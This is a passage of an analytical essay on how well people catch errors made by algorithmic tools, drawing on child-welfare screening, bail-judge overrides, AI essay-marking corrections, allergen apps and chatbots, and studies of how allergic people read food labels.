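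The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and access to the score appears to have reduced harm. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into one index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not the formula for combining them, and a simple count of the visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.100). The benefit is plausible but needs confirmation from another trial.

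The teams with the score seem to have chosen better which families to investigate, though they did not investigate more families or more of those with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children these teams sent them to, compared with 6% without the score. The most informative cases are children with the top score of 20 whom the teams decided not to investigate, since that decision amounts to overruling the score. When teams had no access to the score, these children went on to have almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. With access, the figure was about 0.1 (p = 0.070 for the difference). Grimon and Mills suggest that workers with the score did not have to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed.

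The trial varied access to the score, but every team could overrule it. It therefore shows that people with a score did better than people without one. The researchers would have needed a third group of families, for whom the score alone decided, to show whether overruling it helped, and the law did not allow that.

### Estimating what would have happened

Grimon and Mills estimated the missing comparison instead. They supposed that the tool alone would have investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, which matched the teams' own rate. They then sorted the children in the control group into four sets:

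| | Tool alone would investigate | Tool alone would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Outcome known | Assume the child would have been no worse off |
| Team did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit from the recorded harm | Outcome known |

The assumption at the top right favours the tool, because some of those children probably needed the investigation. Even so, the teams with access to the score had slightly better outcomes than the tool alone, whatever realistic benefit an investigation is assumed to have. The difference was within the margin of error, so the claim in the abstract that people and tool together "would outperform" automation is too strong. But a result this close, under assumptions that favour the tool, is still some evidence for the teams.

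Bail is harder to study. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether he would have missed his court date or committed a new crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this by comparing judges. Suppose that a tool would release 80 of 100 defendants. A judge also releases 80, but she detains ten people whom the tool would release and releases ten whom it would detain. Court records show how the second ten behaved but not how the first ten would have behaved. However, the court assigns cases almost at random, so more lenient colleagues have released many defendants like the first ten. From those colleagues' records, researchers can estimate how many of the tool's 80 would have offended or failed to appear. If the answer is 12, and 14 of the judge's own 80 did so, her overrides raised the rate from 15% to 17.5%. (The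 numbers are invented.)

Because the judge and the tool release the same number of people, the comparison measures her judgment and not her leniency. It is weakest where it extrapolates, which it has to do because even lenient judges detain some people. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several methods, including one that extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated upper and lower limits for everyone else.

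Researchers can also show the score in randomly chosen cases and hide it in others. Wang and Baiocchi describe two ways of analysing such a trial, one of which compares the judge alone, the judge with the tool, and the tool alone. Both teams used data from the same trial, which involved only one judge.

### Judges who overrule the tool

A judge can see things that a tool can't, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but a defendant's demeanour may also sway the judge without predicting much (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026, *Man and Machine*). An override helps only if the judge can tell which evidence is useful.

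Angelova and colleagues studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could overrule a tool's advice on whether to release or detain defendants before trial. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to overrule. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

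An override rate would not have identified that 10%, because the better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often. They also had similar years of experience and overrode it for defendants who looked similar on paper. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

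Angelova and colleagues built a second model that predicted the judges' own decisions from the recorded data. The better judges outperformed this model, so something outside the recorded data must have helped them. The weaker judges did worse than the model, which suggests that whatever else they noticed mostly misled them.

Overrides are relatively easy to evaluate in bail decisions because the law tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, whereas sentencing has several aims. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), found that judges who had a risk score at sentencing were systematically lenient to young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. A judge may reasonably think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old, so this leniency looks like a mistake only when measured by reoffending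 alone. Overrides that differ by race cannot be justified this way. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites a Kentucky bail study in which judges overrode low- and moderate-risk labels more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

It also cites a study from Maryland, where human errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but to follow ones that were too lenient for violent crimes. This pattern is worrying because an error towards leniency resembles a false safe label.

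A recommendation may also protect the judge who follows it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who presumably has less to fear from a release that the tool recommended.

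### What a count of corrections leaves out

FeedbackWriter is AI software that checks student essays against each item in a marking scheme. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested it in an economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants, who could flip any of its judgments with a click. The assistants kept 21,523 judgments and flipped 2,747, or 11.3%. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* reports that they agreed with 88% and corrected the remaining 12%.

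That 11.3% is an override rate, not a catch rate. For a separate check, an expert assessed 60 essays on 35 items each, and the AI matched the expert on 84.6% of the 2,100 judgments. If that accuracy held throughout, about 3,740 of the logged judgments were wrong. Even if every flip was a correction, the assistants caught at most 73% of the errors and left nearly 1,000 in place. If only half the flips were right, the catch rate was 37%. (Lu and colleagues also report an average of 2.83 flips per essay, which implies about 1,990 flips in total and would lower the maximum to 53%.)

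These estimates depend on a single expert, and the assistants' marking varied considerably, so some of the "errors" may be differences of opinion. Lu and colleagues also argue that the AI marks accurately because assistants kept 88.7% of its judgments. This is partly circular, because every wrong judgment an assistant missed raises the figure.

Flips per first draft fell from 4.74 in the first assignment to 0.67 in the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer marking criteria, which made the AI more accurate. Growing complacency probably doesn't explain it, because the assistants swapped conditions between assignments, so those who used the AI on the second had not used it on the first. But the second group may have been less willing than the first to flip judgments in general. Comparing the AI's accuracy on the two assignments would help settle this.

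People also leave errors alone when correcting them serves no purpose. The assistants made only 11 changes to the AI's highlights. In interviews, they said they used the highlights to find evidence and saw little value in correcting them afterwards. They did correct the AI's judgments, because they used those to assign scores.

The assistants said that they judged each item themselves before looking at the AI's answer, and that when the AI was wrong, it was usually too strict. One welcomed this, saying, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." Most of the flips may therefore have corrected false alarms, and if so, they show little about how often assistants caught an essay that the AI had wrongly passed.

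### Conditions that may have helped

The evidence is strongest for the role of independent information. The Allegheny screeners had the correct records. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, and their workers had learned from examples what the score left out. For instance, a child with no history might get a low score, but the law required an investigation if the caller clearly alleged sexual abuse. Neither study varied how much staff knew, so neither can show how much this information contributed.

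The bail results suggest that extra information is not enough, because all the judges had some and most used it badly. Extra information was probably easier to use in Allegheny, where a screener could see an earlier report that the score had missed. A defendant's manner in court is much harder to interpret.

The evidence that having time helps is weaker. The Allegheny researchers believe that having time to inspect the records helped screeners, but they could not test this. In Colorado, the reduction in harm was concentrated among reports that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. However, teams probably talk longer about difficult cases, and access to the score did not significantly change how long they talked. The Michigan assistants spent about as long on each essay with the AI as without it. They may have used the time to check its judgments, but they also wrote more feedback.

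The Allegheny screeners had also learned to do the job before the tool arrived. The researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well, since they might never have practised reading the records without a score. Group discussion may have helped in Colorado, but Grimon and Mills could not detect a difference in harm between larger and smaller teams.

Judges did not make better decisions when they had more at stake. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual habits soon after the election.

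## Tests of automated allergen labels

Call screeners in Allegheny County could make up for wrong scores because they could see the right records. Whether someone with a food allergy can make up for a wrong label depends on how the app produced it. Some apps look up a barcode in a database. Others read the ingredient list through the phone's camera, or estimate the likely allergens from a photo or the name of a dish.

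### How apps produce a label

When the user scans a barcode, the app retrieves the product's stored ingredients and compares them with the allergens the user has entered. Phones read barcodes reliably, so most errors come from the stored entry, which may list an outdated recipe or have an empty allergen field.

An app that reads the packet has to find the ingredient list, turn the image into text using optical character recognition (OCR), and search the text for allergen names. It can miss an allergen if a fold in the packet hides a line, the software misreads a word, or its list of allergen names lacks a term such as "casein", a milk protein. The app may then show the same green result as for a product without the allergen.

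A plate of food has no ingredient list, so the app has to recognise the dish and infer its ingredients from similar dishes or from the name on the menu. It may rightly warn of peanuts in a satay because most recipes include them. But when it relies on the usual recipe, it misses the cashews that one cook grinds into a curry and warns falsely about a pesto made without nuts.

None of these methods can detect cross-contact. At best, the app can repeat a packet's "may contain" warning. Manufacturers in the EU and the US give that warning voluntarily, so a packet without one may still come from a factory that handles nuts.

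An app that matches a photo to a database can also pick the wrong entry. In an example from *UMAMI* (Thapaliya, Huang and colleagues, 2026), pasta with sauce exceeds a sodium limit and vegetable pasta without sauce does not, so software that confuses the two gives the wrong answer even if it applies the limit correctly. In one of the paper's tests, several programs matched photos to nutrient records, and the same fixed rules then answered questions from those records. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 92%, depending on the matching program.

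Even when the researchers gave a small language model, Qwen3-8B, the right records, it correctly answered only 56% of questions comparing two foods. These questions were about nutrients, and looking up an allergen is simpler than comparing two amounts, but an allergen app can match a photo to the wrong record just as easily.

### Reading the packet by camera

*Real-time food allergen detection using OCR-enhanced machine learning techniques* (2025) reports 99% accuracy for a program that predicts whether a product contains any allergen. The researchers trained and tested it on a public table of 400 foods. The program missed about 2% of the foods that contained an allergen, and 4% of its "does not contain" predictions were wrong. Both figures seem to come from one mistake among roughly 80 test foods, so neither is precise.

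The 99% also overstates what the program can do. One column of the table lists each food's allergens, and the researchers merged that column into the text the program read. For almond cookies, the text ended with "Almonds, Wheat, Dairy", which is the answer. Some packets print a similar line, but shoppers can read that without the program. When the researchers repeated the test on ten different parts of the table, average accuracy was 91%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

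The researchers then photographed 40 real packets, half of them with allergens, and the program classified 36 correctly. Accuracy was similar for both kinds of product, so it probably missed about two of the 20 with allergens. With so few packets, the true miss rate could be from 1% to 32%. The paper also mentions 200 test photos in one place and a single wrong prediction in another, neither of which fits 36 out of 40.

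The program's output is also a poor fit for most users. It sorts products into those with an allergen and those without, and the table's allergens include rice, cocoa and pork. A shopper who avoids only nuts would have to reject a lot of food that is safe for her.

Small print makes the task harder. The researchers report that their software recognised about 90% of characters in ten-point type and somewhat fewer below eight points. If it reads each letter correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it reads all six letters of "cashew" correctly only 53% of the time. A program can tolerate a wrong letter or two, but this causes some false alarms. Berengueres (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Agents in the Supermarket?*, notes that EU rules allow lower-case letters only 1.2 millimetres high, or 0.9 on small packets. A height of 1.2 millimetres is roughly seven-point type in a common font.

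The software may also fail to find the ingredient list. Nagayi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Region-Guided Food-Package Evidence Extraction and Abstention-Aware Draft R3337 Screening*, built a system that reads packets to decide whether they need a proposed South African warning about sugar, saturated fat, salt or sweeteners. They had about nine photos of each of 442 products, whereas a shopper would normally take only one. The software detected no ingredient list in any photo of 54 products, and for two more it found the list but recognised no text, so it failed on about one product in eight.

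This system gives no answer when evidence is missing or contradictory. Nagayi and colleagues also record a failed search for an ingredient as "Not detected" and do not treat it as proof that the ingredient is absent. They checked the system by hand on 60 products. With fixed rules alone, it gave answers for 31 products, and 30 were right. When an AI model, Qwen3-VL, rechecked the unclear parts of the photos, the system gave 39 answers, and 38 were right. The one mistake was a false warning, and the system never wrongly cleared a product.

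That record is encouraging but short. The system cleared at most 17 of the 60 products, so even with no mistakes among them, the true error rate for cleared products could be as high as 16%. Some right answers were also based on wrong readings. The AI model read the sugar in a packet of split peas as 0.7 grams per 100 grams instead of 2.7, which made no difference because both figures were far below the limit. Of the model's 75 usable decisions about ingredients, nine were wrong. Misreading whether a product contains an allergen such as cashew would be more likely to change the result, because there is no similar margin for error.

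### Asking a chatbot for something safe

People can also ask a chatbot to suggest food or products that avoid their allergen. In 2023 Niszczota and Rybicka tested ChatGPT's diets for people with food allergies. *Large language models in clinical nutrition* (Belkhouribchia and Pen, 2025) reports that ChatGPT left out the allergen in most cases but made critical errors, such as including almond milk in a nut-free diet. A reader who knows that almonds are nuts can spot that mistake immediately, because the diet lists almond milk by name. The result is also three years old, and current models may not make the same mistake.

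A larger test, like the psoriasis-cream test, concerns substances that cause rashes on contact. In *Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling*, Phadungsaksawasdi, Kamolphasukchuen and Tresukosol (2026) tested 30 contact allergens by asking ChatGPT for products free of one allergen at a time. They used GPT-4 without web access between September 2023 and January 2024, so the model is older than the publication date suggests. For each allergen, they chose five types of product, worded the question in three ways and asked for five recommendations each time, requesting 2,250 recommendations in total. Dermatologists then looked up the products' ingredients.

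| Result | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Free of the allergen | 1,782 | 79.2% |
| Contained the allergen | 40 | 1.8% |
| Contained a related substance that can cause the same reaction | 45 | 2.0% |
| Ingredients could not be found | 195 | 8.7% |
| No specific product named | 188 | 8.4% |

The 79% figure understates how well ChatGPT avoided allergens, because many of the other answers were useless but not unsafe. The 1.8% figure is too favorable, since 85 of the 1,867 products with known ingredients, or about 4.6%, were unsuitable.

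The 1.8% average greatly understates the risk for people allergic to para-phenylenediamine (PPD), a common hair dye ingredient and a well-known cause of allergic reactions to hair dye. Nine of the 15 hair dyes that ChatGPT recommended to them contained PPD, while all 75 products it recommended to people allergic to formaldehyde were free of formaldehyde.

When the researchers repeated the questions for which ChatGPT had named no product, it made 139 more recommendations. Of these, 89 were free of the allergen and one contained it. The dermatologists could not find the ingredients of 46, a third of the new recommendations, compared with less than a tenth of the original ones.

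A patient could find PPD on the hair dye's box if she knew its chemical name. Related substances are harder to spot. Someone allergic to Peru balsam, a fragrant resin, may also react to benzyl alcohol, whose name doesn't suggest the connection. The dermatologists' judgments may also contain errors, because only one dermatologist checked each product and formulas differ between countries.

### Guessing from a photo

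Recent tests using food photos measure ingredients, nutrients or suitability for a disease. None counts missed allergens, but they do show how much a photo leaves out. *FAM-Bench* (Mao, Medisetti and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on whether dishes suit people with conditions such as diabetes or kidney disease. Only 43.1% of the foods that made dishes unsuitable were visible in the photos. When asked to list what they saw, the models named 70% of the visible ingredients.

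With only a photo and the dish's title, the models were right 68.4% of the time when an unsuitable food was visible and 55.8% when none was. When they had the recipe instead, accuracy was 76.2% and 79.6% respectively, so visibility no longer helped. Adding the photo to the recipe changed many answers but corrected about as many as it made wrong. An allergen app that already has a reliable ingredient list would therefore probably gain little from a photo of the dish.

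Mao and colleagues ran the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and newer models may recognise more of what is visible. But even a perfect model would have to guess hidden ingredients from its knowledge of cooking. *OmniFood-Bench* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which such knowledge should have helped. Shown a photo of sweet and sour pork, GPT-5.1 named the dish and its pork, pineapple and peppers. But it estimated about 30 grams of carbohydrate when the true figure was over 80, because it overlooked the sugar in the transparent glaze. It then advised a person with diabetes to eat the dish in moderation, when the right advice was to avoid it.

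The researchers point out that a dietitian would have suspected sugar from the glaze alone. Ground cashew leaves no such clue, and if a model warned about nuts in every brown sauce, most of its warnings might be false alarms.

Familiarity matters as well. Berengueres showed two AI agents the fronts of two packets and asked which product contained less sugar. They were right in 80 of 90 comparisons of products from Australia, the US and Kazakhstan, but in only 25 of 42 comparisons of Swedish products, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Berengueres attributes the gap to the agents' training data, which probably include more about global brands. (The Kazakh products included Nutella and Oreo.)

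Familiarity is a plausible explanation, but the Swedish questions were also harder. By the paper's sugar figures, two Swedish products differed by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 15 to 27 in the other countries. The test also used only 25 products. If familiarity does explain part of the gap, a shopper who sees that her biscuits come from a local bakery has a clue that her app's guess may be poor.

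### Tests that would answer the question

A limited search of preprints and medical papers found no study that gave 2026 models photos, menus or ingredient lists and counted the food allergens they missed. Such a study may exist, but the tests described here can't replace it because they cover older models, other substances or other questions.

A useful test would need many dishes that contain the allergen, with recipes confirmed by the kitchen. Suppose a developer wants to show that its app wrongly clears fewer than one in 1,000 dishes containing nuts. Even if the app made no mistakes, the test would need about 3,000 such dishes to support that claim with 95% confidence. Adding 100,000 dishes without nuts could raise the app's overall accuracy, but it would not help show how often the app wrongly clears dishes with nuts.

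In 2023, the allergy website SnackSafely published a test of Fig, a barcode app that scans packaged foods and shows whether they fit a user's diet. SnackSafely offers its own product-screening service, so it stood to gain if Fig did badly. This conflict of interest matters more for an error rate than for a particular wrong label, which anyone with the packet can check. A tester can raise the error rate by choosing products whose recipes have recently changed. An independent tester would draw products at random from shops and publish the full list, including those the app got right. Database entries also change constantly, so a test from 2023 can't show how reliable Fig is now.

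### What apps tell their users

SnackPro uses the same green "doesn't appear to contain" label for packaged foods and restaurant meals. The label can mean that the app found no nuts in a printed ingredient list, which is fairly good evidence, or that it detected none in a photo of a curry, which is hardly any evidence. Users need to know which kind of evidence they have, but they can't tell from the label.

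"May contain" has two possible meanings, which call for different responses. If it means that the food was made in a shared factory, the shopper can decide whether to accept the risk or contact the manufacturer. If it means that the app could not determine whether a sauce contains the allergen, she should find out what is in it.

Nagayi and colleagues' system separates these cases better. It has one result for unclear evidence and another for missing evidence, so a user could tell whether to look more closely or take another photo. But even with the AI model's help, it gave an answer for only 177 of the 442 products (40%). A shopper might abandon an app that failed to answer three scans in five, so developers have a reason to show green when "not known" would be more accurate.

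Many apps also include an instruction to read the packet anyway. This is good advice, and Phadungsaksawasdi and colleagues give the same advice to patients who consult chatbots. But it is hard to reconcile with the app's purpose of giving a quick answer, because it asks users to check as thoroughly as they would without the app. Children who cannot yet read can't follow the instruction.

### Which errors a user can see

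Whether the instruction works depends on what the user has in front of her. The table compares a shopper holding the packet with a diner who has only a menu or a plate.

| Error in the label | Shopper with the packet | Diner with a menu or plate |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated recipe in the database | Yes, by reading the list | No |
| Misread or overlooked text | Yes, by reading the list | Only if the restaurant shows its ingredients |
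| Unfamiliar ingredient name | Only if she knows the name or the packet explains it | Only if she knows the name and the menu gives it |
| Wrong product or dish matched | Usually, if the app shows what it matched | Sometimes, if the dishes look or sound different |
| Ingredient hidden in the food | Yes, by reading the list | No |
| Cross-contact | Only if the packet warns of it | No |

Every "yes" in the table depends on the packet being right and the shopper reading the whole ingredient list. An online grocery shopper is in much the same position as the diner, because the website may show an old recipe and she sees the packet only on delivery, though she can still check it before eating.

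Designers can make some of these errors easier to see. If the app shows the name and photo of the product it matched and the date of the entry, the shopper can notice that the packet in the photo is an older design. If it highlights the words it read on her photo of the packet, she can see that it skipped the last line. No display can reveal cross-contact or ground cashew, because the app has no information about them.

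### What is left if the user must check anyway

An app can still save a careful shopper some work, mainly by ruling products out. In an invented example, a shop sells 30 kinds of biscuit, 20 of which contain nuts. An app flags 18 of those 20 and wrongly flags one of the ten safe kinds, so it is right about 27 of the 30, or 90%. But 11 kinds get a green result and two of them contain nuts, so a shopper who trusted green would have an 18% chance of buying nuts.

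If she picks up packets at random and reads each ingredient list, she will read an average of 2.8 lists before finding a safe product. If she scans each packet first and reads the list only when the result is green, she will scan an average of 3.1 packets and read 1.2 lists. Scanning therefore saves time only if it takes less than about half as long as reading a list. The app helps more if it sorts the products before she goes shopping, because she then reads the same 1.2 lists without scanning anything.

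In both cases, only the red results save her effort, because she still has to read every packet with a green result before she buys it. If she relies on the red results, she will never consider a safe biscuit that the app wrongly flagged, but that is usually a small loss.

The app can also serve as a second check. If the shopper reads the ingredients list first and then scans the packet, a red result may alert her to an allergen she overlooked or a name she didn't recognise. This makes her safer as long as she reads as carefully as she would without the app. Other people's results suggest that she needs this help. Mao and colleagues gave student volunteers some of the same questions as the AI models, and the students recommended 26.5% of the dishes they should have rejected, compared with 14.2% for the models. Those questions required knowledge of diseases such as kidney disease, and someone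 who has avoided nuts for years would probably do better at spotting nuts.

In a restaurant, the diner repeats the app's check by questioning the staff, and a green result based on a photo is no reason to ask fewer questions. The app could be more useful in restaurants if it suggested what to ask. For a brown curry, it could suggest asking the cook what thickens the sauce.

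## What people with food allergies notice on labels

Many allergen apps tell their users to read the packet as well. That advice protects people only if they find the allergen when they read. In 2002 Joshi, Mofidi and Sicherer, of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York, tested this ability without any software. They showed labels from ordinary commercial products to 91 sets of parents whose children had food allergies, and asked whether each product contained a food their child had to avoid. NutraIngredients' *Labels confusing for food allergy sufferers* (2002) gives the results:

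| Allergen | Parents avoiding it | Parents who found it in every product |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | 60 | 4 (7%) |
| Soy | 27 | 6 (22%) |
| Peanut | 82 | 44 (54%) |
| Wheat | 16 | 14 (88%) |
| Egg | 45 | 42 (93%) |

The milk result is so low partly because parents had to get all 14 labels right. If a parent reads each label correctly 82% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 14 right is only 7%. By the same calculation, the peanut result corresponds to 88% per label, since there were only five peanut products. Parents were probably only a little worse at finding milk than peanut.

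Their mistakes were probably related, though, because a parent who doesn't know that casein is a milk protein will miss it in every product she buys. The researchers criticised terms such as "casein" and "whey" for milk, and the most common peanut mistake concerned a chocolate product labeled "trace peanuts".

Some parents also made mistakes by being too cautious. Of the 27 who avoided soy, 13 rejected products whose only soy ingredients were soybean oil or soy lecithin, which the researchers did not count as allergenic.

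Training may have helped. Among families with a perfect score for milk or soy, 90% had met the clinic's dietitian, compared with 43% of those who made at least one mistake. But no more than ten families had a perfect score, and families who see a dietitian may be more careful to begin with.

*Difficulties of caregivers of cow's milk allergy patients in understanding the labeling* reported similar accuracy in a smaller, later test, in which 28 parents read 75.7% of labels correctly. By then, "casein" and "whey protein" were among the terms parents recognised most often, while "lactil" and "caramel color" caused the most mistakes.

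### Plain names for allergens

The 7% figure can't apply to parents reading packets today, because labelling laws have made their task easier since 2002. Manufacturers in the US have had to name eight major allergens clearly since 2006, according to Children's Hospital Los Angeles' *Understanding Food Labels*, and sesame has since been added to the list. *Precautionary labelling of cross-reactive foods* gives examples from American and European rules, under which "starch" becomes "wheat starch" and "lysozyme" becomes "lysozyme, containing egg". A parent no longer has to know that casein comes from milk if the word "milk" is printed beside it.

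The laws cover only the listed allergens, so an American who is allergic to mustard may still not know whether "spices" includes it. They also don't regulate statements like "trace peanuts", which misled more parents in 2002 than any other peanut label.

*Poor understanding of allergen labelling by allergic and non-allergic consumers* (Holleman, van Os-Medendorp and colleagues, 2021) tested readers under the newer European rules. In one experiment, 102 Dutch adults, 54 of them with a food allergy or intolerance, rated how risky 18 packaged foods with invented brand names would be for someone with an allergy. Six of the foods listed peanut as an ingredient, six carried the warning "may contain peanut", and six didn't mention peanut.

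Among allergic participants who did better on a test of health literacy, 74% to 94% judged a product risky when peanut was in its ingredient list, depending on the product. The test itself involved interpreting a food label, so even fairly skilled label readers failed to call these products risky 6% to 26% of the time.

Some participants who were counted as missing the peanut may have noticed it but given a middling answer, because the researchers reduced a five-point scale to two categories. About 40% of the allergic participants were not allergic to peanut, and a person who avoids milk has less practice at looking for peanut. But participants knew that the study was about allergen information, which a tired shopper may not be thinking about.

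### Warnings that readers discount

In Holleman and colleagues' experiment, participants with allergies took "may contain peanut" less seriously than those without. Of the participants with allergies, 58% judged products with this warning risky, compared with 82% of the others.

Experience gives people with food allergies some reason to discount precautionary warnings. *Accidental allergic reactions to food in adolescents and adults*, a review, reports that between 17% and 68% of manufactured foods carry one, and that only 10% of the products with a peanut warning contained detectable peanut. Obeying every warning also takes time and money. *Precautionary labelling of foods for allergen content* cites a survey in which shoppers who avoided these products spent 39% more time finding suitable food and paid 11% more than shoppers without allergies.

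The hospital doctors who overrode allergy alerts faced a similar problem, since most of the alerts were false. But if one warning in ten is true, someone who ignores the warnings on 50 products will eat about five that contain peanut. In *Caregivers Often Ignored Labels in Anaphylaxis Emergencies in Kids* (Allergic Living, 2017), Montreal allergist Moshe Ben-Shoshan describes parents who keep buying a "may contain" bar because their child usually tolerates it. Past tolerance is weak evidence because the amount of stray nut can differ between batches.

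People also try to tell serious warnings from trivial ones by their wording. In a second experiment, Holleman and colleagues found that participants considered "produced in a factory which also processes peanut" less risky than "may contain peanut". But manufacturers choose the wording, and no rule ties a phrase to a level of risk. In an American and Canadian survey reported by Medical Xpress (2016), a third of consumers wrongly believed that these statements depend on the amount of allergen in the product, and almost half wrongly believed that the law requires them. Users may well discount an app's orange "may contain" result in the same way.

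### Why accidental reactions happen

Tests show whether people can find an allergen on a label when asked to. Studies of accidental reactions show what went wrong at home or in a shop, but they only cover cases where someone had a reaction.

The UK's Food Standards Agency paid for a pilot scheme in which doctors and nurses could report allergic reactions online. Turner (2024), in *Using NHS Data to monitor trends in the occurrence of severe, food-induced allergic reactions*, describes 213 reports of reactions to food. Prepacked food caused 61 (47%) of the 130 reactions whose circumstances were known. The packet listed the allergen as an ingredient in at least 36 of those 61 cases.

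Some of the 36 were not failures of label reading, because the families didn't yet know about the allergy. Only 15 of the 61 people who reacted to prepacked food had reacted to the same allergen before. In 10 of those 15, nobody had checked the ingredients.

Across all kinds of food, 61 reactions involved an allergen that the person was known to react to. In 19 of them nobody checked the ingredients, and in ten someone checked but didn't notice the allergen. That does not mean that people miss the allergen in a third of their checks, since nobody reports a packet that a parent read and put back on the shelf. Suppose that families check 90% of what their child eats. The unchecked 10% would then have caused 19 reactions and the checked 90% only ten, which would make unchecked food about 17 times as dangerous. (The 90% is invented.)

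The reports contain almost no information about adults, because 208 of the 213 patients were 18 or younger. The scheme also captured fewer than 5% of accidental reactions in the UK, so the families in the reports may not be typical.

In a Dutch study, *Accidental allergic reactions in food allergy*, Michelsen-Huisman, van Os-Medendorp and colleagues (2018) asked 157 adults with confirmed allergies to report every accidental reaction for a year. Seventy-three of them reported 153 reactions, and the researchers received the labels for 52 of these. Nineteen of those labels did not list the suspected allergen, either as an ingredient or in a warning. Patients had read the label in 36 cases.

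Michelsen-Huisman and colleagues don't say how these two groups overlap, but the numbers set a limit. Even if all 19 incomplete labels were among the 36 that patients read, the other 17 must have mentioned the allergen. So in at least 17 of the 52 cases, or about a third, the patient read a label that mentioned the allergen and ate the food anyway. Some of them must have overlooked the word or disregarded a warning, and the published figures can't separate the two. (Turner's summary of this study says that the other 33 labels declared the allergen as an ingredient, but some of them may only have carried a warning.)

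Canadian researchers have broken down the causes in two other studies. One, described in Allergic Living, interviewed 92 families after a child had emergency treatment for anaphylaxis. Packaged food was involved in 32 of the reactions. In ten of these, the adults in charge said the label was unclear, and in the other 22 they had ignored it. The other study, *Role of food labels in accidental exposures in food-allergic individuals in Canada*, surveyed 1,454 people with food allergies or their caregivers, of whom 47.8% had experienced an accidental exposure.

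| Study | Label not read or ignored | Label read but unclear or misunderstood | Allergen not on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, 29 reactions to a known allergen | 19 | 10 | Not separated |
| Canadian emergencies, 32 reactions to packaged food | 22 | 10 | Not separated |
| Michelsen-Huisman and colleagues, 52 labels | 16 not read | At least 17, including ignored warnings | 19 |
| Canadian survey, people with an accidental exposure | 28.6% not read, 8.3% ignored a warning | Part of the 47.0% who blamed "inappropriate labelling" | Part of the same 47.0% |

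(In the Dutch row, some of the unread labels may also have been incomplete.)

In the two studies of children, more reactions followed labels that were unread or ignored than labels that were read and misunderstood. The Dutch adults were at least as likely to react after reading a label that mentioned the allergen as after not reading one. A reminder to read the label would therefore have been more useful to the children's families than to the adults, some of whom needed to notice more or take warnings more seriously.

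The Canadian survey is the largest of these studies, but it relies on people's own explanations, and some people may find it easier to blame the label than to admit that they didn't read it. The survey also predates the stricter labelling rules that Canada introduced in August 2012.

American evidence is less specific. *The Risk of Undeclared Allergens on Food Labels for Pediatric Patients* summarises a study by Fleischer and colleagues in which 87.4% of preschool children's allergic reactions came from accidental exposure. The causes included forgetfulness, lapses in supervision, misread labels, cross-contact and manufacturers' errors, but the summary doesn't give the share of each. The introduction to *Allergen labelling*, a study of Dutch food labels, also states that each cause's contribution is not exactly clear.

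### What no reader can find

By the Dutch figures, patients who read every label perfectly and obeyed every warning would still have had 19 of the 52 reactions (37%), because the allergen was not mentioned on those packets.

In *Accidental food allergy reactions*, Blom, Michelsen-Huisman and colleagues (2018) analysed foods that had caused reactions and found eight allergens that the ingredient lists didn't declare. Some may have entered through cross-contact on a shared production line. Neither a careful reader nor an app can detect an undeclared allergen from the packet alone.

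Teaching people to read labels better could prevent some reactions to declared allergens, but only manufacturers can prevent the rest, by controlling cross-contact, correcting labels and warning when a real risk remains. Researchers who calculate a catch rate for allergic users should use only packets with declared allergens, because including undeclared ones would count users as missing something that nobody could see.

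### Asking about food that is not prepacked

Restaurant customers often have no ingredient list and have to rely on a menu or staff. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Food Standards Agency surveyed 780 adults with a food allergy, intolerance or coeliac disease, and 184 parents of affected children. Only 132 of the adults had severe reactions, so the averages mostly describe people at lower risk than the woman with the curry.

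About half the adults (53%) said they always or very often ask staff about allergens when ordering. 48% said they tell staff about their condition that often, compared with 62% of parents on behalf of their child. Some stay silent because they feel uncomfortable talking about it in company or in a busy restaurant, and others because they are eating somewhere familiar and assume the food is safe.

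On their most recent purchase, 51% of the adults received written allergen information and 38% received spoken information. One in five received both, which the agency now recommends. 22% saw no information and didn't ask for any, and only 3% asked and received none. People with severe reactions were about as likely as the others to see nothing and not ask (18%, compared with 22% to 23%).

Of the adults surveyed, 87% were confident that printed allergen information is reliable, but only 75% were confident about spoken information. While 74% found staff helpful, only 50% found them knowledgeable, and 30% said that staff don't understand their requirements.

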